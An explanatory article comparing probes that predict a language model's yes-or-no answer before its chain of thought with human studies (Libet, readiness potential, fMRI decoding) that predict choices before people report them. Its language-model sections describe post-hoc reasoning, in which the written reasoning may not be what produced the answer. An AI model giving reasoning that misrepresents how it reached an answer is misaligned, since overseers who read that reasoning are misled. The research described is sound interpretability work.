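# Predicting a Choice Before It Is Explained: Early Answer Decoding in Language Models and Pre-Conscious Decision Decoding in Humans

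## The two experiments and the ideas they need

Early decoding of a choice means using the internal activity of a person or machine to predict the choice before it appears in a report, an action or a written answer. Since the early 1980s, neuroscientists have compared brain recordings with people's reports of deciding. More recently, machine learning researchers have run a similar comparison on language models, which are programs trained to continue a text.

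In the human experiment, *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011), twelve students lay in a brain scanner with a button under each index finger and could press either one at any moment. The scanner ran throughout, and a letter on a screen changed every half second. Each student noted the letter showing when they first became aware of their decision, pressed at once, and then picked that letter out from a few alternatives, which gave a reported decision time. The design derives from *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983), in which students flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt the urge. A spot of light circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and the students reported where it had been when they first felt the urge. They always used the same hand, so they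 chose only when to move.

In the language-model experiment, reported in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five small models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. (Mbappé is a footballer, and a studs-up challenge is a kind of foul.) Each prompt contains four worked examples, lists yes and no as options A and B in random order, and ends with "Let's think step by step:". The model then writes some reasoning and an answer. Cox and colleagues recorded the model's internal state at that last colon, before it had written a word, and tried to predict the answer from the recording.

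Both experiments test whether a choice is made before the process that seems to produce it. For models, *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) frames this as whether a model thinks and then decides, or decides and then thinks. In the human experiment, the conscious decision takes the place of the thinking. The parallel is loose in two respects. First, the student reports only the time of the decision, while the model gives only reasons. Second, the question about Mbappé has a right answer, but the choice between buttons does not. A model may answer an easy question without any reasoning, much as a person knows that two and two make four, and it is then unsurprising that its answer can be predicted.

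### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list using the lists for earlier tokens. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. In Qwen3.5-4B, one of the models studied in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026), an activation holds 2,560 numbers and layer 32 is the last.

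The model uses the last layer's activation at the newest token to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

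p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.7, which Cox and colleagues used in their experiment, the probabilities become about 77% and 23%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%.

Sampling limits how accurate early prediction can be. The activation at the last token of the prompt is the same on every run, because random sampling has not started. If the model then answers yes in seven runs out of ten, a decoder reading that activation can do no better than predict yes every time and be wrong in three runs out of ten. In such a case, only a leaning toward yes exists before the reasoning, even if a decoder can read it clearly.

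A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) gives the order as x → r → a, where x is the question, r is the reasoning tokens and a is the answer. When the model computes the answer, it uses both the question and the reasoning tokens. The reasoning can therefore change the answer, but the question can also affect it directly, through a route that the arrows leave out. A reader can't tell from the text which route produced a given answer.

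The five models that Cox and colleagues studied write out their reasoning because the prompt asks for it. Developers have since built reasoning models, using rewards for good results to train them to deliberate before answering. According to *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), such a model puts its reasoning between two markers and its answer after the second, so a researcher can tell exactly where the reasoning ends and the answer begins.

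### What EEG and fMRI record

Electroencephalography, or EEG, measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. A single nerve cell's signal is too faint to register. According to Williams and Henson (2018), in *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience*, the EEG signal comes from tens of thousands of neurons firing together, mostly near the brain's surface. EEG tracks changes from one millisecond to the next but locates them poorly, because the tissue and bone between the brain and the electrodes smear the voltages. Meyer-Baese, Watters and Keilholz (2022), in *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*, put its spatial resolution at 10 to 20 millimetres. The slow drift that Libet and colleagues studied is small compared with the rest of the brain's electrical activity, so they averaged recordings from 40 movements to see it. Such an average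 can show a clear early rise even if the recordings of many single movements do not.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects how active brain tissue changes the balance of oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood around it. The scanner measures this change in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Meyer-Baese and colleagues give voxel widths of 3 to 4 millimetres for ordinary scanners and 0.4 to 0.5 millimetres for the most powerful ones. Bode and colleagues used 1-millimetre voxels and took an image every 1.5 seconds.

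The blood response is slow, however, peaking five to six seconds after the neural activity and lasting about three seconds. Williams and Henson estimate that fMRI can distinguish two events only if they happen about a second or more apart. Because of the delay, an image taken three seconds before a button press mostly reflects neural activity from several seconds before the image. fMRI is therefore good at finding which pattern of activity goes with left and which with right, but weak at finding exactly when the pattern arose. EEG has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

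Language models have neither problem, because a researcher can record every activation at every layer and token without noise and can rerun the same model on the same prompt. The remaining difficulty is working out what the 2,560 numbers in each activation vector represent.

### How to train and score a decoder

A decoder is a rule that takes a recording and returns a guess about the choice. Researchers build one from cases whose outcome they already know. The name for a decoder that works on a model's activations is a probe, and Cox and colleagues' probe is about as simple as one can be. They took 500 questions, averaged the activations that preceded a yes, averaged those that preceded a no, and subtracted:

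w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

The result, *w*, points from typical no activations towards typical yes activations. The score of a new activation is the cosine of the angle between it and *w*, which is high when the two point the same way. Bode and colleagues used a support vector machine, a standard method for finding the flat boundary that best separates two groups of patterns. They applied it to one small sphere of voxels after another across the front of the brain.

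The important score is the one on held-out cases, which were not used in training. With 2,560 numbers per case and 500 cases, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the groups were assigned by coin toss, so success on the training cases means very little. Cox and colleagues held out 500 further questions. Bode and colleagues divided each scanning session into ten runs, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and rotated until every run had served as the test. Cox and colleagues' reported score is still slightly inflated by chance, because they scored the probe at each layer on the held-out questions and reported the best of several dozen results.

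Chance level is the score a decoder would get with no information about the choice. With K equally common options it is 1/K, so 50% for two and 20% for five. It is higher if some options can be ruled out. In one test, Han and colleagues predicted which wrong candidate a model would name next. A probe could score 1/(K − 1) just by avoiding the right answer, so they used that as the chance level. Chance is also higher when some options are more common than others. If someone presses left 60% of the time, a decoder that always guesses left will be right 60% of the time. Bode and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating one left pattern and one right pattern per run, regardless of the number of presses. Their percentages therefore describe patterns pooled over a run, which are easier to decode than a single press.

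People also have habits from one press to the next. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (Lavazza, 2016) recounts that Lages and Jaworska predicted "spontaneous" choices from the preceding choices alone about as well as others had from brain voxels. A permutation test can partly address this problem. Researchers shuffle the labels many times, repeat the analysis on each shuffled version, and count how often the result matches the real score.

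Chance also affects a decoder's accuracy more when there are fewer test cases. On 500 cases, a decoder that guesses at random scores between about 46% and 54% in 95% of tests. Ten runs with two patterns each provide only 20 cases for one person at one moment, and on 20 cases the same decoder scores 60% or better about a quarter of the time. Bode and colleagues therefore ran their statistical tests across the whole group.

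Studies of people mostly report accuracy, the share of correct guesses, while Cox and colleagues report AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that a randomly picked yes case gets a higher score than a randomly picked no case, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three yes cases score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, three no cases score 0.65, 0.6 and 0.55, and the decoder says yes to any score above 0.5. It says yes to all six, so its accuracy is 50%. Its AUC is 1 because every yes case scores higher than every no case; accuracy is low only because the cut-off is in the wrong place. Conversely, if nine cases in ten are yes, a decoder that gives every case the same high score is 90% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

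Accuracy and AUC therefore need to be converted to the same measure before they are compared. Lavazza cites about 60% accuracy for fMRI prediction of a left or right press up to seven seconds ahead, and Cox and colleagues report AUCs above 0.9 on most of their tasks. If the two options are equally common and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, 60% accuracy corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64, and an AUC of 0.9 to an accuracy of about 82%. The gap is still wide, but narrower than a direct comparison of 60 with 90 suggests.

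A good score shows that the recording contains information about the choice, but not that the brain uses it. Williams and Henson call this the most important caution for the method, and it applies equally to probes. A poor score is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since another decoder might find it.

### Four events in a choice

Much of the disagreement about these experiments comes from confusing four events. A choice becomes predictable when some decoder first predicts it better than chance, and a better decoder may well do so earlier. It becomes fixed at commitment, after which nothing in the rest of the process changes it. A person reports the choice by saying that they have decided, and a model reports it by writing in its reasoning which answer it is heading toward. Finally, the person acts on the choice, or the model writes it down as its final answer.

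All four can occur at different times, as when someone orders dinner at a familiar restaurant. A woman has ordered the risotto on nine of her last ten visits, so before they sit down her friend can predict that she will order it again, and will probably be right. At 7:10 she says she will have the risotto, though she would still switch to fresh sole. At 7:15 the waiter recites the specials, which don't include sole, and after that nothing at the table would change her mind. She orders at 7:20. Her choice was predictable before she arrived, reported at 7:10, fixed at 7:15 and acted on at 7:20. The friend's correct prediction doesn't show that the choice was already fixed when they sat down, because the specials could still have changed it.

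In the experiments by Libet and colleagues, participants sometimes felt an urge to move and then did not move. In a few series, they also made movements that surprised them, and they could recall no urge beforehand. Lavazza points to theories of action that separate deciding from initiating. On these theories, a person could consciously decide well before the movement and leave only the trigger for later. In language models, Cox and colleagues distinguish an answer that has formed early from one that cannot be overridden, because giving a model misleading reasoning can still change the answer it would have given without any reasoning. Han and colleagues add that a chain of thought often names several candidate answers, so the one a model is about to write may not be its final answer.

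Commitment is the hardest of the four events to observe because it depends on what would have happened if something had intervened. Bode and colleagues could time the report by the letter, the action by the button and predictability by the decoder. They could not time commitment because nobody interrupted the students to see whether they would switch. With a language model, a researcher can stop the reasoning halfway, replace it or alter the activations, then let the same model finish from the same point.

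## The readiness potential: predicting when a person will move

In 1965 the German neurologists Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke described a slow change in scalp voltage before voluntary movements. Their participants repeated one movement for a few minutes at a time, at moments of their own choosing. *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) reports that participants were told to avoid any rhythm and to pause for at least 15 seconds between movements but not much more than 25. On average, the voltage near the top of the head began to grow more negative a second or more before the movement. Kornhuber and Deecke named this drift the Bereitschaftspotential, or readiness potential, and took it as a sign that the brain was planning and preparing the movement.

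The drift has an early and a late part, and most of the dispute is about the early part. According to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (Guggisberg and Mottaz, 2013), the early part starts about two seconds before the movement, is equally strong on both sides of the head, and peaks over the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements. The late part starts about 0.4 seconds before the movement and is strongest over the motor cortex opposite the moving hand.

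Researchers record EEG continuously, cut out the few seconds before each movement, align these segments at the moment of movement and average them. Averaging over 40 movements shrinks unrelated voltage changes by a factor of √40, or about six. Because every segment ends in a movement, the average can't show whether the same drift also occurs at other times without a movement following.

### Libet's timing experiment

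Benjamin Libet and his colleagues at Mount Zion Hospital in San Francisco wanted to know whether the conscious decision to move comes before or after this drift begins. They tested six right-handed students in series of 40 movements. The students timed their urges by the circling spot of light, on a clock face with 60 marks about 43 milliseconds apart.

Libet and colleagues also checked how well people read such a clock. In some series, they applied a weak stimulus to each student's skin at irregular times and asked when the student had felt it. They knew the true time, so they could measure the error, which averaged about 50 milliseconds. In other series, the students reported when they became aware of moving. The times they gave for wanting to move were reliably earlier than the times they gave for moving.

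In the series where students said all 40 movements had been spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, according to Libet's later account (1999). On average, the students reported deciding about 200 milliseconds before the movement, or 150 after correcting for the error in reading the clock. The readiness potential therefore began some 350 to 400 milliseconds before the reported decision.

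The original experiment had only six participants, but the order of events it found has held up fairly well. Braun, Wessler and Friese pooled the later experiments in *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (2021) and found a pattern largely consistent with the original. But only six studies had measured the most important interval, from the start of the brain signal to the reported decision, and its pooled estimate was very uncertain.

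### From the timing to an unconscious decision

Libet's argument runs as follows:

1. The readiness potential begins about 550 milliseconds before a spontaneous movement.
2. Its onset marks the moment at which the brain starts to bring about that particular movement.
3. The conscious intention to move appears only about 200 milliseconds before the movement.
4. If the conscious intention started the process, it would have to appear before the process began or just as it began.
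5. Therefore an unconscious process starts the movement.

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a voluntary act unconsciously, before any awareness that the person can later recall. Libet also thought that a person could still consciously veto the movement.

Apart from the problems with the clock reports, the argument also depends on the onset of the readiness potential marking the start of a particular movement. Guggisberg and Mottaz list several findings that suggest it does. The potential is usually absent before tics, muscle jerks and other involuntary movements. It tends to start earlier when people plan the movement in advance. Its early part is larger when people choose between movements, and larger before a sequence of movements than before a single one. Electrodes inside the brain pick it up mostly in regions that control movement.

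They also list contrary findings. Similar slow negative drifts occur when someone expects a stimulus but doesn't need to move. Some spontaneous movements happen without a preceding readiness potential. And if the onset of the readiness potential were the unconscious cause of the conscious decision, people should report deciding earlier when the onset is earlier, but Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer found in 1999 that the two times did not vary together.

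The clock may also alter the signal. Several groups have found that the readiness potential starts earlier when people attend to their own decisions. The students in Libet's experiment had to do this, so part of the 350-millisecond gap may come from the instruction to watch for the urge.

### Noise and a threshold

Schurger and colleagues proposed a different account of the early drift, in which activity in the motor system constantly fluctuates and a movement begins when that activity happens to reach a threshold. Models of this kind were already standard for decisions about what people see, where activity rises as evidence comes in. A participant told to move spontaneously has no such evidence, so the fluctuations in the model are mostly noise.

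The model follows a single number, *x*, which stands for how close the motor system is to starting a movement. At each small step in time, *x* changes by

Δx = (I − kx) Δt + c ξ √Δt.

- *I* is a constant upward push, which Schurger and colleagues call urgency. It represents the participant's knowledge that they should move before too long.
- *k* is the leak. It pulls *x* back down, and it pulls harder the higher *x* is.
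- ξ is a fresh random number at each step, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and *c* sets how large the random changes are.
- Δt is the length of the step. The random part grows with √Δt because independent random changes partly cancel.

Each trial starts at *x* = 0 and ends when *x* first reaches the threshold. Schurger and colleagues fixed *c* at 0.1 and the step at 0.001, then chose the other values to match how long their participants waited before moving. The best fit was *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298.

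These values show what makes the model move. The random term averages zero, so the average level, *m*, changes by (I − km)Δt at each step and stops changing when I = km. It therefore settles at

m = I / k = 0.11 / 0.5 = 0.22.

Starting from zero, the average of *x* gets within 5% of that value after about six seconds. It levels off at about three quarters of the threshold, which is 0.298, so without noise *x* would never reach the threshold and the participant would never move.

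With noise, *x* reaches the threshold easily. Once the process has settled, *x* varies around 0.22 with a standard deviation of c/√(2k), or 0.1 here. The threshold is only 0.078 above that average, about 0.8 standard deviations, so *x* would spend roughly a fifth of its time above the threshold if nothing stopped it there. Urgency makes a movement likely within the next several seconds, and the noise determines exactly when it happens. If the threshold were twice as high, it would be almost four standard deviations above the average, and *x* would practically never reach it.

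### How averaging backwards makes a ramp

The model has no early event that could count as a decision to move, but its output closely resembles the readiness potential when researchers analyze it as they would EEG. Schurger and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials and found the first threshold crossing in each. They took the segment of output before each crossing, aligned the segments at the crossing and averaged them. They then inverted the average because the readiness potential is a negative voltage.

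The ramp comes from two features of the procedure. First, the researchers picked the moment when each trace crosses the threshold, so every trace is at 0.298 at that moment. Second, *x* changes gradually, with each step starting where the last one ended, so a trace at the threshold was probably above its usual level a moment earlier. In the settled process, the correlation between two values of *x* falls from about 0.61 when they are one second apart to 0.37 when they are two seconds apart, so several seconds before the crossing, the traces are spread around their ordinary average.

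A simplified calculation gives the shape. After a chance peak, *x* falls back towards 0.22, quickly at first and then more slowly. The settled process looks the same run forwards or backwards, so the average climb to a peak mirrors the average fall from it. If *x* is at the threshold now, its expected value *s* seconds ago was

0.22 + 0.078 e^(−0.5s).

That gives 0.231 four seconds before the crossing, 0.249 two seconds before, 0.267 one second before and 0.298 at the crossing. The full simulation rises more steeply at the end because it uses only first crossings, so every trace must have stayed below the threshold until then. In both cases, the average curves smoothly upwards for seconds, although nothing in any single trial began when the average started to rise.

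Weather records would show the same pattern. If someone took every July day on which the temperature first passed 30 degrees and averaged the temperatures of the preceding week, the average would climb towards the hot day, because one day's weather resembles the next. The climb wouldn't mean that a hot day was already certain a week earlier, since many other warm spells peak at 28 degrees.

Many single recordings show no such ramp. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025) cites work in which the voltage went negative before about two thirds of individual button presses and positive before the rest.

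Aligning data to an event can also make decoding results misleading. In *Predict or classify*, Rusconi and Valleriani (2016) simulated a walker who steps left or right at random between two walls, each with a light button on it. The walker presses a button on reaching a wall, but the power is on only at rare, random moments, so most presses do nothing. The walker usually crosses the room many times between flashes, so its current position does not predict which light will flash next. Rusconi and Valleriani collected the steps before each flash, aligned them to the flash, and trained a support vector machine to distinguish left trials from right ones. Its accuracy rose above 50% long before the flash.

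The decoder succeeded because the alignment gave it the time of the flash, which someone watching the walker live wouldn't know. A walker near the left wall 20 steps before a flash probably won't have time to reach the right wall. Decoding from aligned data means predicting which event will happen when one is known to be two seconds away, which is easier than predicting what will happen next without that information.

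The same difference matters for predicting when people will move. Some brain-computer interfaces must detect an intention to move from a continuous signal, with no cue for when it will occur. Schurger and colleagues note that the readiness potential has not been a very good predictor in such systems. Under their model, this may be because the signal often rises towards the threshold and falls back, causing false alarms. Recordings from single neurons give a sharper signal. Guggisberg and Mottaz report that Itzhak Fried and colleagues (2011) used neurons in the supplementary motor area to estimate the time of movement with an average error of 152 milliseconds. Schurger and colleagues reply that those recordings, too, came only from periods that ended in a movement.

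### Testing the noise account

Schurger and colleagues compared the model with data from 16 participants who repeated Libet's task, each pressing a button with the thumb 50 times. The EEG analysis included 14 of them, because two showed no readiness potential. They set the model's parameters using only how long people waited, yet its averaged output matched the readiness potential from 3 to 0.15 seconds before the press (r² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match). This is good support for the model, although many processes could produce a smooth rising curve.

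The model stops 0.15 seconds before the press because Schurger and colleagues think the threshold crossing happens at about that point. They suggest using the word "decision" only for the crossing. Their participants reported first feeling the urge 152 milliseconds before the press on average, so on this account the neural decision and the reported one come at about the same time, and the gap that Libet found disappears. The crossing may not be a full commitment, however. Schurger and colleagues compare it to tipping the first domino in a row, after which the rest will normally fall unless someone is quick enough to pull one out.

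They also tested a prediction that the older account does not make. If activity fluctuates constantly, it should sometimes be close to the threshold even when a person is not about to move, and a person startled into moving at such a moment should respond faster. They repeated the task for 150 trials, adding a click that could sound at random during each one. Participants had to press the button as fast as possible when they heard it. The researchers then compared each participant's fastest third of responses with the slowest third.

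Over the half second before the click, the voltage was more negative in the fast trials than in the slow ones (p < 0.005, 13 participants). The participants could not have been preparing for the click, since they didn't know when it would come. They said "coincidence" whenever a click came just as they were about to move, and the researchers dropped those trials, about 4% of the total. Fast and slow responses were spread evenly over the waiting period, so readiness had not simply built up as each trial went on.

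The result shows that a slow negative drift can arise without a planned movement and can speed up the movement that follows. It is weaker evidence that such drifts determine when people move of their own accord. Guggisberg and Mottaz point out that slow negative voltages also accompany changes in attention, and an attentive person would also respond faster to a click. Schurger and colleagues say they have shown only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity.

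### Decisions not to move and decisions that matter

Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller tested a different consequence of Libet's argument in *Brain preparation before a voluntary action* (2010). On each trial, participants heard a tone and decided whether to tap a key. If the readiness potential marks an unconscious decision to move, it should be absent, or at least weaker, when a person decides not to move. Trevena and Miller found the negative drift before both kinds of decision, and it was no stronger before decisions to move. The drift is therefore not a decision to move, but it could still be general preparation, since a person who might tap has reason to get ready before deciding.

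In Libet's task, nothing depends on when the student flexes a wrist, and the instructions rule out having a reason for choosing one moment over another. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, asked whether the readiness potential also precedes choices that people care about. Participants rated 50 charitable causes and later saw the names of two charities at a time, side by side. In consequential trials, they pressed a key to choose which charity should receive $1,000. In arbitrary trials, both charities received $500 whichever key they pressed. The screens and movements were the same in both conditions, and participants were to press as soon as they had decided.

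The 18 people in the analysis treated the two conditions differently. In consequential trials, they took an average of 2.13 seconds when the choice was easy, meaning they had rated the charities far apart, and 2.52 seconds when it was hard, meaning the ratings were close. They picked the charity they had rated higher in 99% of the easy trials and 83% of the hard ones. In arbitrary trials, they took about one second whether the ratings were close or far apart, and they picked the higher-rated charity about half the time.

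Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary choices. Over the last second before the press, the voltage fell about seven times as steeply as it did before consequential choices, where the slope was close to zero. Of the 18 participants, 14 showed a reliable downward slope before arbitrary choices and 5 showed one before consequential choices.

Showing that a signal is absent is harder than showing that it is present, so Maoz and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit each possibility. Values below 1 favour absence, and values below about a third are moderate evidence for it. In their original analysis of the size of the readiness potential before consequential choices, the Bayes factors were 0.47 for hard cases and 0.97 for easy ones, too close to 1 to be conclusive. When they measured the voltage against a baseline closer to the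 movement, the Bayes factor for all consequential choices together fell to 0.33. The Bayes factors for the slopes were 0.09 and 0.31. The potential was therefore much weaker before consequential choices, and probably absent.

People responded more slowly in consequential trials, which might have blurred the signal. Maoz and colleagues checked this by comparing each person's faster consequential trials, which averaged 1.63 seconds, with their slower arbitrary trials, which averaged 1.40 seconds. The readiness potential still differed between the two.

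This is a serious problem for the view that the potential reflects movement preparation in general, because people have to prepare the key press in both conditions. The lateralized readiness potential, a later difference in voltage between the two sides of the motor cortex, fits that description better, because it reflects preparation of one particular hand and was the same in both conditions. Maoz and colleagues explained the results by extending the accumulator model so that noise near the supplementary motor area triggers arbitrary choices, while a separate process that compares the charities' value triggers consequential ones. In consequential choices, the noise is at no particular level when the person moves, so averaging backwards from the movement gives only a slight slope.

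The experiment undermines generalizing from Libet's wrist movements to decisions about money, careers or right and wrong. Maoz and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that people make consequential choices consciously, and they did not ask participants when they had decided. Other brain activity must come before such choices, and some of it may be unconscious.

### Preparation or noise after 2012

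Some later evidence suggests that noise crossing a fixed threshold does not fully explain the readiness potential. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had participants wait for a target to appear. In one condition they could skip the wait whenever they liked, and in the other they skipped when told to. The EEG became more uniform across trials before both kinds of skip, but more so when participants chose the moment themselves. A leaky accumulator could reproduce this only if its input noise also fell before a self-chosen action. The researchers interpreted the pattern as a sign of a consistent preparatory process, which may work partly by reducing the noise.

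Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, revised the model himself. The original used white noise, in which each random number is independent of the last. Noise in the brain drifts slowly, so he used drifting noise instead. He also treated the readiness potential as the accumulator's noise input rather than its output level. The new version predicted that the shape of the potential would depend on how long people waited, and that people who waited longer would report an earlier urge relative to the movement. He confirmed both predictions, but in the 2012 data rather than in new participants.

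The revision also changes the best-fitting parameters to *I* = 0.1, *k* = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.1256. Without noise, the level would settle at 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, which is above the threshold. Urgency alone would now cause a movement, and noise would only affect when it happened. The claim that the average never reaches the threshold therefore applies only to the 2012 version with its parameters. In both versions, the average still ramps up without an early decision causing it.

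*Probing for intentions*, a 2025 EEG study, describes the noise model as a simple explanation of both the ramp and the waiting times, but says the readiness potential's meaning and its role in starting an action are still contested.

Kong, Barlerin and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness*, also examined the effect of the clock. Twenty-five people wearing virtual-reality headsets watched a dot circle a clock face at Libet's original speed and pressed a key whenever they chose. In some blocks they reported when they had decided to press, and in others when they had pressed. Reporting the decision made the early part of the readiness potential larger, while reporting the press made the late part steeper. Kong and colleagues interpret the larger early part as extra preparation while the intention forms, so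 they still treat the potential as preparatory. But the result complicates Libet's inference, because he took the early part as evidence that the brain prepares the movement before the person is aware of deciding. The size of that early part depends on what the person is attending to.

Cheron and Cebolla (2026), in *The performance of mind*, accept that activity builds gradually to a threshold but deny that the build-up is unconscious in origin. Libet's students had consciously agreed to flex a wrist before any readiness potential began. On this view, the person's existing intention guides the build-up, and only awareness of the exact moment arrives late. The accumulator model is compatible with much of this. Schurger and colleagues say that participants carry out the instruction by bringing their baseline activity closer to the threshold, where a fluctuation can push it over. The conscious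 intention would then explain why the student moves at all during the trial, and the fluctuation would explain exactly when.

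## Brain patterns that predict which option a person will choose

Libet's students chose only when to move, and predicting what a person will choose is a different task. If someone goes to lunch at noon every day but picks the restaurant on a whim, we can easily predict when they will go but not where. The accumulator model covers only timing, because it describes a single level rising to a single threshold and doesn't represent different options. Early answer decoding in language models predicts which answer the model will give, so the comparable human experiments are those in which a person picks between options and a decoder predicts the choice.

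Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer ran an early experiment of this kind in 1999, using Libet's clock but letting people choose between the left and right hand on every trial. According to Guggisberg and Mottaz, the hand-specific lateralized readiness potential began about 800 milliseconds before the movement. People reported deciding about 350 milliseconds before it. On trials where this potential began earlier, people also reported deciding earlier, which was not true of the ordinary readiness potential. The brain signal was therefore specific to one hand about 450 milliseconds before the reported decision, a gap short enough for errors in the clock reports to matter.

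### Left or right, seven seconds ahead

In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues, in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, used fMRI to look much further back in time. Their task, which Bode and colleagues later repeated, used a stream of letters as the clock. People waited 21.6 seconds on average before pressing a button, and they reported making 88.6% of their decisions in the last second before the press.

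In his doctoral thesis, *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*, Chun Siong Soon (2017) explains that 36 people first tried the task outside the scanner. The team scanned 14 of them and later dropped two because of how they behaved during the scan. To qualify, a person had to press the two buttons about equally often, with a split no more uneven than 65 to 35. The team did not tell the participants about this rule, because people who try to balance their choices have to keep count and may start to plan.

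The researchers trained a support vector machine on small spheres of voxels across most of the brain, separately for each two-second step from 10 seconds before the press to 16 seconds after it. Activity in two regions predicted the choice before people reported making it. One was the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and the other included the precuneus, towards the back between the two hemispheres. The frontopolar signal predicted the choice 7 seconds before the reported decision. Because the blood response lags behind neural activity, Soon and colleagues estimate that the underlying activity came up to 10 seconds before the decision. Guggisberg and Mottaz put the accuracy of these early predictions at 55% to 60%, where chance is 50%.

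Left and right choices differed only in the fine pattern of activity across voxels in the two regions. Neither region became more active overall as the decision approached, which may be why earlier studies missed the difference.

Soon and colleagues also trained decoders that could predict when the decision would come up to 5 seconds ahead, mainly from activity in the supplementary motor area and the region just in front of it. The frontopolar cortex and precuneus did not carry information about timing until just before the decision. Early on, activity in different parts of the brain predicted the choice and its timing, which is a good reason not to treat the readiness potential as evidence about what a person will choose.

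A control experiment told people when to choose a button and made them wait before pressing it. Activity in the frontopolar cortex predicted the button while people were choosing, and activity in the precuneus predicted it during the wait. Soon and colleagues suggest that the frontopolar cortex may make the decision and the precuneus may store it until the person becomes aware of it. But people in the control experiment chose consciously, so the experiment can't show that the frontopolar cortex had already made a decision seven seconds early in the main task.

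Bode and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more powerful, 7-tesla scanner and scanned only the frontopolar cortex. They too selected participants in advance, choosing people who pressed neither button more than twice as often as the other, took 15 to 50 seconds per trial, and afterwards described their choices as spontaneous. In the scanner, one of the twelve students took 58 seconds per trial and pressed the right button 61% of the time, so they analyzed only the other eleven.

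Decoding accuracy first rose above chance about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision and reached 57% just before it, with a standard error of 1.7 points. This is strong statistical evidence that brain activity contained some information about the coming choice. The 57% is probably a little too high, because it comes from the best of many brain locations.

The replication was also less exact than it appears from the similar numbers. The predictive region was in the left hemisphere, whereas the original one was in the right. Accuracy fell when Bode and colleagues increased the radius of the spheres from three voxels to four, and they found nothing significant with even larger spheres.

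When people choose between pressing with the left or right hand, the decoder might be detecting early preparation of a finger movement. *Predicting free choices for abstract intentions* (Soon et al., 2013) addressed this by having people choose whether to add or subtract numbers, in a task that separated the choice of operation from any choice of hand. According to *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* (Lages, Boyle and Jaworska, 2013), the decoder reached about 60% accuracy up to 4 seconds before the reported decision, in 17 participants selected from 34. The predictive regions were again the frontopolar cortex and the precuneus. This makes finger preparation an unlikely explanation, but all three fMRI studies come from John-Dylan Haynes's group, so they do not independently confirm one another.

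### Single neurons and EEG

Electrodes inside the skull can record single neurons, though only in patients who need the electrodes for medical reasons. Lavazza reports that Fried and colleagues (2011) recorded 1,019 neurons in 12 people who chose when to move a finger. Using 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, they predicted a decision to move with more than 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the person reported it. Writers often quote this figure alongside the fMRI results, but it measures how accurately the researchers predicted whether a person would move, not which movement the person would choose.

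According to Guggisberg and Mottaz, the activity of neurons in the medial frontal and temporal lobes predicts the choice between left and right with about 70% accuracy, more than a second before the reported intention. This is clearly more accurate than fMRI, though fMRI can predict the choice much earlier.

Other fast signals appear little or no earlier than the reported decision. Guggisberg's group measured very fast oscillations in the motor cortex of seven people. The difference between left and right choices appeared 194 milliseconds before the movement, and people reported deciding 255 milliseconds before it. The two times did not differ reliably, so the motor cortex showed no sign that the brain had chosen a hand before the person knew.

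A more recent EEG study, *Exploring the neural correlates of spontaneity* (Jeay-Bizot, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2023), supports the same conclusion. One group pressed a left or right button at a set time, and another group either pressed or did not press. Everyone did the task in three ways: following an instruction, deciding in advance, and deciding at the last possible moment. When people decided in advance, a support vector machine could predict the choice about 600 milliseconds before the movement. When they chose left or right at the last moment, it did no better than chance until very close to the movement. Spontaneous decisions about whether to press at all were predictable earlier, about 500 milliseconds beforehand. The slow drift in voltage, however, began at least a second before the spontaneous left or right presses, and Jeay-Bizot and colleagues conclude that this early drift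 at best reflects a general readiness to move.

These results are preliminary and come from a conference abstract. They don't contradict the fMRI findings, because scalp electrodes could hardly pick up a pattern that varies over a few millimetres of frontopolar cortex. But the results do suggest another explanation for Haggard and Eimer's 800 milliseconds. When people set their own pace, some may pick a hand well before they feel ready to move, and their choices would then be predictable early for the same reason that preplanned ones are.

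### What 60% accuracy amounts to

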